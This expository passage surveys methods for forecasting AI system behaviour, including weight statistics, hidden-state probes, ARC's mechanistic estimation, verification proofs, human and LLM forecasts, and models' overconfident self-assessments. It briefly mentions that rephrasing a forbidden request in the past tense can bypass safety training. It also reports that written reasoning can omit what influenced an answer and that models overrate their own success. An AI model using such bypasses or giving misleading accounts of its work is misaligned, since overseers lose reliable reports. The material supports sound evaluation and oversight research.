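Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI research should routinely make this sort of prediction. Most researchers describe a model after training, and developers then try to correct whatever they dislike. These corrections are often fragile. For example, rephrasing a forbidden request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training. Biderman and colleagues want a science that explains why training produces a behaviour. They would measure its progress by whether researchers can first predict a property before training ends, then adjust training while it is under way, and finally design training to produce the property.

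Their example of a good prediction is Charles Darwin's. In 1862 he saw an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar must exist. Naturalists found it more than four decades later. AI research has few predictions like this. Developers can forecast loss and some benchmark scores, and researchers have begun trying to predict social bias and how much of its training data a model will memorise. For memorisation, a partly trained version of the same model is a better guide than a fully trained smaller model. Biderman and colleagues warn that such forecasts could be made by fitting curves without understanding anything. That might not matter to a buyer, as long as the forecasts were right and the training method stayed the same.

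Developers often change how they train models, which limits how widely the successful theories apply. McCoy and colleagues left out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, though they think a complete analysis has to include every kind of training a system has had. The results for o1, a model from 2024, suggest that training in reasoning reduces the effect of probability without removing it. But a newer model may decode nearly every sentence correctly, and the theory would then predict only where the few remaining errors are likely to be.

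Reasoning also changes what the length theory predicts. A model has a short program for parity only if it can write down a running result before answering, and reasoning models write a great deal before they answer. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension of C-RASP, but its guarantees still assume an idealised learner. An outsider may not know which lengths exceed those in a commercial model's training data. Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether the theory's limits matter for models trained on very long texts.

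Tools make a larger difference, because a system that can run code can decode rot-13 with a one-line program that works as well on nonsense as on news. McCoy and colleagues suggest this for ciphers, and Veitsman and colleagues suggest a copy-and-paste tool for long strings such as DNA sequences. A forecaster then has to predict whether the system will use the tool when it should, which neither theory covers.

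A hospital could still use these ideas to choose test cases for a summary tool. If the model tends to produce probable wording, mistakes should be more common where a patient's record contains an unusual value or an unexpected diagnosis. If repetition causes copying errors, long medication lists with many similar entries deserve extra checking. Both are guesses by analogy from ciphers and meaningless Latin, so the hospital would have to check them against real summaries.

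## Predicting from what is inside the trained model

Some researchers hope to predict how a trained network will behave from its weights and the activity they produce, much as an engineer calculates the load a bridge can bear from its dimensions and materials before any traffic crosses it. Unlike learning mechanics, which studies what a kind of training tends to produce, this approach examines one finished network. It is difficult because a network can have billions of weights, and researchers must work out what they imply about behaviour. Methods range from rough rankings of whole networks to mathematical proofs. Those that offer the most certainty have so far worked only on networks far smaller than today's language models.

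### Statistics of the weights

The simplest way to inspect a network is to reduce its weights to a few summary numbers. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) calculated such numbers for hundreds of published networks without any training or test data.

Each layer's weights form a table, or matrix. Multiplying this matrix by a copy of itself with the rows and columns exchanged gives a square matrix, whose *eigenvalues* show how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. In a layer with random weights, the eigenvalues stay within a limited range. Training adds some much larger ones, and in many well-trained networks their frequency follows a power law:

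frequency of eigenvalue λ ∝ λ^(−α)

Eigenvalues near 100 are a hundredth as common as those near 10 if α is 2, and a ten-thousandth as common if α is 4. A low α means that a few strong patterns dominate the layer, which is a sign of successful learning according to the theory behind the method. One overall score is the average, across layers, of α times the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue. A lower score suggests a more accurate network.

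Martin and colleagues compared such scores with simpler ones that measure only the overall size of the weights. The simpler scores correlated well with the reported accuracy of well-trained networks but often failed to distinguish well-trained networks from poorly trained ones. The power-law scores did better at both. A later analysis of networks from a public contest was less favourable. In that analysis, α ranked networks of the same depth well but could do poorly when their depths differed, and the reverse was true of the size of the weights.

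A forecaster can also learn from examples how a network's weights relate to its accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) describes predictors trained on a collection of 120,000 image-recognition networks. Using simple statistics of the weights, they accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy. They could also rank networks trained on a different image dataset. But there is no collection of that size for large language models with known success rates.

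A more basic limit of any score calculated from the weights alone is that it stays the same in every setting, so it can't show where a model will succeed. At Stanford, far more of the summaries were usable in the clinic than in the nurses' pilot, but if both pilots had used the same model, its score would have been the same in both. Such a score might still help a buyer choose between two models.

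### Signals before an answer

A forecaster can estimate how likely a language model is to succeed on a particular request from the activity inside the model as it reads the request, before it writes anything. Each layer represents the request as a list of thousands of numbers, called a *hidden state*. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of success. Researchers choose the weights to fit the model's successes and failures on earlier requests. For example, if a hidden state had only three numbers (2, −1 and 0.5) and the weights were 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, the total would be 0.9 and the probability would be 1/(1 + exp(−0.9)), or 71%.

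*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on general trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. When a model replied "I don't know", its probe score tended to be low. But the probes predicted poorly on questions that required mathematical reasoning, so a probe can fail when the new task needs a different kind of ability.

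Probes also work for programming. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. Longer requests may be harder, so the study first removed anything in the hidden state that was linearly related to the request's length. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, so the probe detected something more than length. However, it was tested on the same general kind of problems it was trained on.

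Reasoning models are harder to predict because they do much of their work after reading the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tried to predict whether the most common of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, would be correct. When the model was set to reason at length, a linear probe on its hidden state reached only 0.64. A small neural network given the same hidden state reached 0.76, which suggests that much of the information was still present but no longer in a form that a linear probe could use.

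Another option is to wait until the model has begun to write. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on 412 replies that had not stated an answer within their first 48 tokens. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, though this figure is imprecise because only 45 of the replies were wrong. Such a probe is worth using only if it predicts success better than the text alone, and when comparing different questions, surface features of the text did about as well as the probe.

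A hospital with access to the model could use a probe to send doubtful requests to a person, but it would first need examples from its own work, each marked right or wrong, which in effect means running a small trial. A probe trained on trivia might also be of little use for summaries, since a long summary can be right about the diagnosis and wrong about a dose.

### Forecasts from one reasoning trace

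In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) use the text of a single run of a reasoning model to predict how the model would behave in further runs. A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, so people who read it to judge how the model reached that answer can be misled. Levy and colleagues therefore train a second model, a *behaviour forecaster*, to find any patterns in the text that predict later behaviour, including ones a person might not recognise. The forecaster starts as a copy of the model it will forecast.

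The forecaster learns to predict two things. The first is how often the model would repeat its answer. Levy and colleagues ran the model ten times on each problem. If seven runs gave the same answer, the target for each of those seven was 6/9, the share of the nine other runs that agreed with it. The second is how much each part of the problem matters. If the model gives an answer in all ten runs, but in only four after the researchers delete a sentence, that sentence scores 0.6.

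The main tests used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on math word problems, factual claims and logic puzzles. Levy and colleagues measured how well the forecasts matched the true order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For repeated answers, the forecaster scored 0.571, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about 0.31 when they read the same text. Its lead was smaller for deleted sentences, where it scored 0.731, compared with 0.672 for GPT-5.4 and 0.690 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computing power.

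Its results in unfamiliar settings were much weaker. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two of the three sets of problems and tested them on the third, before and after some further training on that third set:

| Unfamiliar problems | Repeated answers, before | Repeated answers, after | Deleted sentences, before | Deleted sentences, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.368 | 0.641 |
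| Logic puzzles | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.661 |
| Word problems | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.650 | 0.846 |

The first forecaster's predictions of repeated answers on logic puzzles were useless until it had trained on such puzzles. Levy and colleagues say deployment would require training on a much broader range of tasks.

A model may also give the same wrong answer every time. The forecasts could help a hospital find summaries that would change from one run to the next, or see which line of a record influenced a conclusion, but someone would still have to check whether the conclusion was right.

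### Estimates by deduction

Probes and behaviour forecasters both learn from a record of past runs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to calculate how often a network will do something from its structure, without such a record. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director, Paul Christiano, says this is far off. Anyone can give GPT-5.6 random mathematics problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He contrasts this with physics and mathematics. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of a table, for example, researchers can almost always find out why, and their calculations then agree with the simulation.

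The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls estimates based on what is inside a trained model *mechanistic*. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the term has no clear definition. Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, an assumption that every trial relies on.

The essay illustrates the rule by estimating whether whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones. Ordinary sampling would give an estimated lead of 4 percentage points for even cases overall. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the two kinds should be equally common and that one number's result doesn't help predict another's. The checked numbers then contribute a lead of 40 and the rest an estimated lead of zero, so the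 estimated overall lead is 40 in 1.07 billion. This estimate may be terrible if the argument is wrong, but ARC believes that in such cases there is always a better argument to find.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a small transformer would predict a particular next token when given random strings of tokens. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of strings, such as English words or fragments of code. They chose next tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion runs of the model. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few to see most of these tokens even once.

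*Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce a rare token, tests many similar inputs, and gives each result less weight to allow for how rare such inputs are. *Activation extrapolation* can estimate the token's probability without finding any input that produces it. Suppose a token appears only when two parts of the model's activity are both high. In 1,000 runs, each part is high ten times, but never both at once. If the parts are independent, the token should appear in 10/1,000 × 10/1,000 of runs, or one in 10,000.

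Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still prefer to develop extrapolation, because importance sampling relies on search, which can fail where reasoning would succeed. For example, a program might scramble its input so thoroughly that nobody could find an input leading to a given output, but it would still be easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the scrambled results as random.

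The ranking of the two approaches was less reliable than it looked. Many of the estimates were zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a forecaster wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that allows zeros and added a new method, which estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, if a tenth of the remaining states pass each of six increasingly strict thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

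When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method came first on two models and tied for first on the third. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who mostly fears missing a danger might therefore prefer their method, while one with little time to investigate false alarms might not. All these results concern single tokens and artificial inputs, whereas harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens and often a series of actions.

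*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ARC, shows how to estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them. For example, a common kind of unit in these networks outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input follows a standard bell curve, the unit's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 1,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.018.

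The method extends this sort of calculation through the whole network. It carries forward the average activity in each layer and how the units vary together. For greater accuracy, it can also carry forward measures of departure from a bell curve. For networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was larger with two hidden layers, but with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

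The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Its typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, using about as much computation as drawing 5,700 samples. That many samples would almost always include no such event.

These networks were untrained and had about 330,000 weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method begins with bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them, but in a trained network other, more specific departures can matter much more. The method would need information about which departures to track, and ARC hasn't yet worked out how to produce it.

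That advice may not be recoverable from the finished model, which is a problem for the comparison with a bridge. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that its code reveals only which outputs follow from which inputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, inspecting them would not help. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms. A buyer who has only the finished model could not do this.

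The Alignment Research Center (ARC) largely accepts Worden's point that an exact theory of a network would be as large as the network. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be that large and incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm could use it to calculate an estimate. This answers Worden's point if the calculation takes less compute than running the network enough times to measure the same quantity.

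*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests that estimates deduced from a network's mechanism may hold up better than estimates from past results when the inputs change. But the calculation still requires a description of the new inputs. ARC acknowledges that nobody could deduce how often people ask for help with homework rather than relationships, so someone has to collect examples. A hospital could collect patients' records without running the AI tool on them, but it couldn't yet use them to estimate the tool's performance from its mechanism. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

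### Proofs

Unlike a deductive estimate, which can be wrong, a proof gives a limit that the network can't exceed. A *verifier* is a program that finds such limits for a whole region of inputs at once.

Suppose a small network reads a sensor value *x* and sets a pump's speed, which must stay below 1.15. One unit outputs *x*, another outputs 1 − *x*, and the network adds them. The verifier has to cover every *x* from 0.4 to 0.6. Each unit's output then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the verifier concludes that their sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that the speed stays below 1.15. The true sum is always 1, but the verifier's calculation leaves out that one output falls by as much as the other rises.

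Dividing the region in half gives a tighter limit. For *x* between 0.4 and 0.5, the first unit is at most 0.5 and the second at most 0.6, so the sum is at most 1.1. The same limit holds for the other half, so the pump stays below 1.15 across the whole region. This takes two calculations with one input, but halving the range of each of 100 inputs would take about 10³⁰ calculations. Better verifiers track some of the relationships between units and divide only where necessary. They can handle image-recognition networks with millions of weights, but usually only for small changes to a particular picture.

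Knowing how a network works can shorten a proof of its accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this on tiny transformers that read several numbers and output the largest. The most direct proof is to run the network on every input. For inputs of ten numbers, each with 64 possible values, that would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But if researchers have worked out that the network gives more weight to larger numbers, they can check that it does so for each pair of numbers and calculate how much the rest of the network could interfere.

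*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a verifier takes a network's weights and the researchers' explanation of how the network works, and returns a minimum accuracy that the network is certain to reach. A false explanation lowers the guaranteed accuracy or lengthens the proof but can't make the guarantee false, so both measures also show how good the explanation is.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better leads to shorter proofs. But wherever the explanation of the model leaves something out, the proof must assume the worst case, and these assumptions add up until the guarantee is too weak to be of much use. The researchers suggested replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones, which would make the proof more like ARC's estimates. Their transformers had one layer and lacked components that every large language model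 has.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone will understand large models well enough for this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards more immediate problems. Cammarata, of the research company Goodfire, is more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, a proof would also require understanding how the neurons act together.

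The remaining objection, which would apply to a network of any size, is that a proof covers only the inputs and the requirement that somebody has described mathematically. Most workplaces have no such description. David Dalrymple and colleagues, who proposed *guaranteed safe AI* in 2024, accept that a proof is only as good as its model of the world. They want the design process to include building that model and stating precisely which outcomes are unacceptable. They reply that the model doesn't have to be complete or certain, since it can allow for a range of possibilities wherever people are unsure.

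This reply is reasonable for an infusion pump, because engineers could allow for any plausible flow rate, patient weight and sensor error, then prove that the dose stays within a limit. It doesn't yet help with a summary tool, because there is still no exact definition of a successful summary.

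## Asking people and language models to forecast

A physician who is told what a summary-writing tool does can estimate how often its summaries will be sound, and so can a language model that reads the same description. Neither needs to define a sound summary exactly, look inside the trained model, or run it on the ward. Both rely on background knowledge, for example that newer systems usually beat older ones and that a job with many steps goes wrong more often than a job with one. Asking them can be useful because this knowledge has some predictive value, even without a theory to organise it. To measure how much, researchers compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as always predicting the average score or always predicting that the newer system will do better.

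### What people infer from one answer

Users often judge a system by the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such judgements. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects from law to arithmetic.

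For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They revised it mainly when the two questions seemed related, and more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. The revisions were regular enough that a small language model could predict many of them.

A language model's abilities don't always go together as a person's would. Llama-2 70B, for instance, calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic sum wrong. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. If a user gives the first model only arithmetic, the model gets every question right. If the user concludes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal amounts of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it gets a third of the questions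 wrong, even though it can do everything the first model can.

Vafa and colleagues then compared typical human expectations with the answers of eight real models. GPT-4, the most capable, matched expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. It came last when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, because people were too confident about the questions it got wrong. The differences under this second weighting were small, however, with all eight models scoring between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1.

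Also in 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues, some of whom later developed ADeLe, reported in *Nature* that language models did better on tasks that people find easier, but that users could not count on a correct answer even on the easiest tasks. Larger models with more training in following instructions were also less likely to decline a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so their particular mistakes are mainly of historical interest.

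People's habits probably change more slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers, so they knew how accurate it was at each task. For every 10 points higher participants rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their initial rating for the next task was about 3 to 4 points higher. As they saw its answers, they then adjusted their ratings about half as much as probability theory implies they should have. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 60%, a typical participant would have lowered it only to about 70%.

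A nurse at Stanford who had heard good things about the clinic's summaries might therefore have expected too much of the shift summaries and been slow to notice the difference. Another experiment, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), found that people predicted other people's choices substantially more accurately than an AI model's. Participants tended to expect the model to make the same choices they would.

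### Forecasts from a description

Experts and language models can also forecast a result without seeing any answers. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tests this with EvalCast, a collection of 2,290 results from 1,519 research papers. Each result is GPT-4's or GPT-4o's score on a task. The forecaster reads a description of the task and how the researchers ran it, with the dataset's name and all results removed, and predicts the score from 0 to 100.

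| Forecasting method | Average error on 2025 papers, in points |
|---|---|
| Always naming the average score | 23.0 |
| Using the scores of tasks with similar descriptions | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, an open language model | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.8 |

GPT-5's error was about a third smaller than the error from guessing the average score. That shows real skill, especially since the average was calculated from the test results, which a forecaster wouldn't have. But an error of 14.8 points is still large. If GPT-5 predicts a score of 70, the true score could easily be 55 or 85, a difference that would matter to most buyers.

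In a small pilot, seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each made 20 predictions. Their predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average on the same items. GPT-5 did better than the students. Seven students can't represent human experts in general, but their results don't suggest that the task is easy for people.

Predicting which of two scores would be higher was easier than predicting the scores themselves. Park and colleagues paired results from the same paper, dataset and model that differed only in which part of the dataset the model attempted. GPT-5 put these pairs in the right order much more often than chance, particularly when the scores were far apart. Its accuracy at ordering them was nearly 20 percentage points higher than Qwen3-32B's, although the two models' average errors in predicting individual scores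 differed by only about 5 points. A hospital might therefore get useful advice about which of two jobs to give a tool first, even if the forecast success rate for each job is quite inaccurate.

GPT-5 might have memorized some of the published scores. To test this, Park and colleagues collected 79 results from 52 new papers and had GPT-5 forecast them before search engines had indexed the papers. Its average error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for predicting the average, so its skill doesn't depend on memorization. Letting it search the web reduced the error to 14.1. On the 23 results where its confidence was above 50%, the error was 9.3.

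Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest forecasting errors. In 34, the forecast was too close to the score for random guessing. In 32, it underestimated how mistakes accumulate over several steps. In another 22, it was based on the assumption that a model's general ability would carry over to the task.

EvalCast tests forecasts for new tasks but not for new systems. By 2025, people had written a lot about GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a forecaster could draw on all of it. The task descriptions also came from finished papers, which explain a task more fully than a hospital manager's first proposal would.

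### A competition to predict answers

*The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, by the Stanford University lab AIMS, gives the rules for a contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The contest tests forecasts for many systems at once. Each team submits a program that estimates the probability that a given system will answer a given question correctly. The program receives the question's text and a description of the system, including its harness and reasoning effort, but it can't run the system. All the test questions come from benchmarks that AIMS keeps private.

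For each system and benchmark, AIMS splits the questions at random into two halves. The program can see how the system did on up to 31 questions from one half, and it has to predict the results on the other. It makes its predictions six times, after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 graded answers. Each round gets a Brier score, where lower is better, and the final score is a weighted average:

0.1*B*₀ + 0.2*B*₁ + 0.2*B*₃ + 0.2*B*₇ + 0.2*B*₁₅ + 0.1*B*₃₁

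Here *B*₃ is the Brier score after three answers. In AIMS's example, a program's scores fall from 0.22 to 0.18, 0.145, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09, for a total of 0.14. Half of the total depends on the rounds with three answers or fewer, so a program does better if it forecasts well from little evidence. Only the first round is a forecast without any trial on the benchmark, and the others measure how well a program learns from a very small trial.

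The deadline for entries was 20 November 2026, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*, and NeurIPS scheduled its competition sessions for 11 and 12 December. AIMS had published no final results by 5 December, but two teams had described their entries.

One entry uses no language model at all. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, ignore the text of the questions and predict the same probability for every question in a benchmark:

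(2*m* + *s*)/(2 + *n*)

The prediction is (*s* + 2*m*)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of questions the system has answered so far, *s* is the number it got right, and *m* is a starting estimate based on public results on other benchmarks. The starting estimate counts for as much as two answers. With a starting estimate of 0.5 and one correct answer out of three, the prediction is (1 + 1)/5, or 0.4.

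This simple program had a Brier score of 0.188 in its one online run, compared with 0.25 for always saying one half. On public data it scored 0.200, and almost all of the improvement over 0.25 came from the graded answers. Its score was 0.253 before the first answer and 0.174 after 31. Ergun and colleagues had calculated the starting estimates from more than 17 million public responses, but starting every system at 0.5 would have done just as well on this data. Average results from other benchmarks were evidently a poor guide to a new one, but a handful of trials helped a lot.

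### What a system's name reveals

The other team, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), used a language model's estimates instead of the public averages. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, a few facts about it and up to eight sample questions, then asked what share of the benchmark's questions the system would get right.

Their program doesn't take this estimate at face value. It first moves the estimate a quarter of the way towards one half, so 0.9 becomes 0.8. The adjusted estimate then counts for as much as four graded answers:

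prediction = (correct answers + 4 × adjusted estimate)/(answers seen + 4)

If the system gets one of its first three questions right, the prediction falls to (1 + 3.2)/7, or 0.6. Ergun and colleagues' formula gives 0.4 on the same evidence if it starts from one half, so the language model's estimate still has a large effect after three answers. After 31 answers, the estimate has 11% of the weight. The full program also uses other information, such as the language model's rating of each question's difficulty.

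Shan and colleagues calculated how many of a system's own graded answers would be needed to estimate its success rate as accurately as this estimate did. On 277 combinations of a system and a benchmark from the competition's public data, the number was about four, with an uncertainty range of zero to ten. On 400 combinations from other benchmarks, it was about eight, and the typical error was 0.13, roughly half the error from guessing 50%.

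These figures support informed judgement, but they also show that it replaces only a little testing. A hospital that has already installed a summary tool could learn as much from having a physician check eight summaries as from an informed estimate. The estimate is more useful to a hospital that would have to sign a contract and connect the tool to its records before it could check any summaries.

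In five trial runs of the competition, the program's Brier score before the first answer was 0.199, about a fifth lower than a 50% guess would score. The estimate reduced the error in 33 of 39 cases. But on eight public benchmarks that the team had not used while developing the program, the estimate made no measurable difference to the overall score. In simulations, its advantage faded after about seven answers.

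Nearly all of Claude's forecasting skill was in comparing systems. When shown only the names of two systems and the sample questions, it picked the one that did better on the same benchmark 81.7% of the time, and 82.0% when it also had their full descriptions. It was much worse at judging which questions were hard. On four of five large benchmarks, its estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. A forecaster like this might help a hospital choose between two tools, but it would be less help to a physician deciding which summaries to check.

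A forecaster's knowledge about a name may include published scores or a reputation based on them, so the most informative tests use material from after the forecaster's training. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training ended, Claude ordered pairs of systems correctly only 2 percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the newer system (the uncertainty range was 1 point worse to 6 points better). GPT-4.1, an older model, beat the same rule by 21 points on systems from before its training ended but did 4 points worse than the rule on later ones. Part of that drop may be because the later systems are harder to rank, since a statistical formula based on names and release dates also did worse on newer systems.

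A hospital ward is more like the new benchmarks than the old ones, because nobody has published how any tool performs there. On this evidence, when the task is new, a language model adds little to a forecast based on the release date, which is free to look up. Published scores on other benchmarks did better, ordering 83% of pairs of recent systems correctly in one comparison, so they are the better choice for a buyer who has them.

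### Systems that forecast their own success

One might expect an AI system to predict its own failures better than an outsider would. If an agent could tell beforehand which jobs it would fail, it could leave them to a person. Lowering every estimate can correct a forecaster that is too optimistic on average, but it won't help one that can't tell likely successes from likely failures.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was too optimistic, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, but successive Claude models did improve.

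The researchers then offered models a series of nine contracts, each of which paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. They chose tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Most models chose sensibly given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

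Longer jobs are harder to judge. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 software tasks that typically required changes to several files. For each task, one copy of a model wrote the code and another estimated the chance of success, either beforehand or after reading the finished code. The last two columns show the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

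| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code didn't help and may have made the estimates worse, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. Asking several models wouldn't have helped either. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

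Kaddour and colleagues also adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's later estimates to fit its actual results, which almost eliminated the average gap between estimates and success rates. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the adjusted estimates are little more informative than using the model's average success rate for every task, which a manager could get by counting successes.

Newer results show the same problem. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) had models predict their success at tasks done by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

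GLM-5.2's forecasts of its own success had a Brier score of 0.21 on the easier of the two benchmarks, against 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. Always predicting one half would have scored 0.25. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of its attempts, and someone who knew this and predicted 72.8% every time would have scored about 0.20, slightly better than the model's own forecasts.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 household tasks in simulated homes. Before starting each task, the model predicted which parts it would complete and gave its confidence in that prediction. The models usually predicted that they would complete nearly everything, which was too optimistic, but their confidence still helped to separate correct predictions from wrong ones, with AUROCs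 from 0.72 to 0.87. The choice of tasks may partly explain these scores, because the tasks ranged from waving a hand to jobs with several linked goals, and even a crude forecaster could guess that the simpler ones were more likely to succeed.

Models also differ in whether they overrate or underrate themselves. In *AgentTime* (2026), models scored their own programming work after finishing it. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently rated itself too highly, while Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 percentage points. A buyer who applies one model's correction to another could therefore make the estimates worse.

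Asking a model how well it will do at a whole kind of work seems no better than asking about single tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill, given a description of the task, was a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance. Probes of models' internal activity predicted success on factual questions better than stated confidence did, so a model's reports may also omit useful information that its internal activity contains. A hospital could use a tool's stated confidence to decide which summaries a physician should check first, but it would need a record of past successes and failures to know how well that confidence predicts errors.

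### Scoring developers' predictions

Developers know more about their systems than most outsiders do, and they regularly assure regulators and customers that a system will behave well. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published by the research organisation GovAI, proposes testing whether developers can support these assurances with accurate forecasts. In a *prediction evaluation*, a developer sees the results of one set of tests, predicts the results of another, and is scored on accuracy.

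Chan imagines a country where developers need a licence to release certain risky models. A developer submits a model with its test results, and the regulator prepares new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. The developer's staff read a detailed description of the new tests in a supervised room, where they can't run the model. They predict whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator compares their predictions with the model's actual results. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator has reason to trust the developer's safety claims less. It could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release or delay the release.

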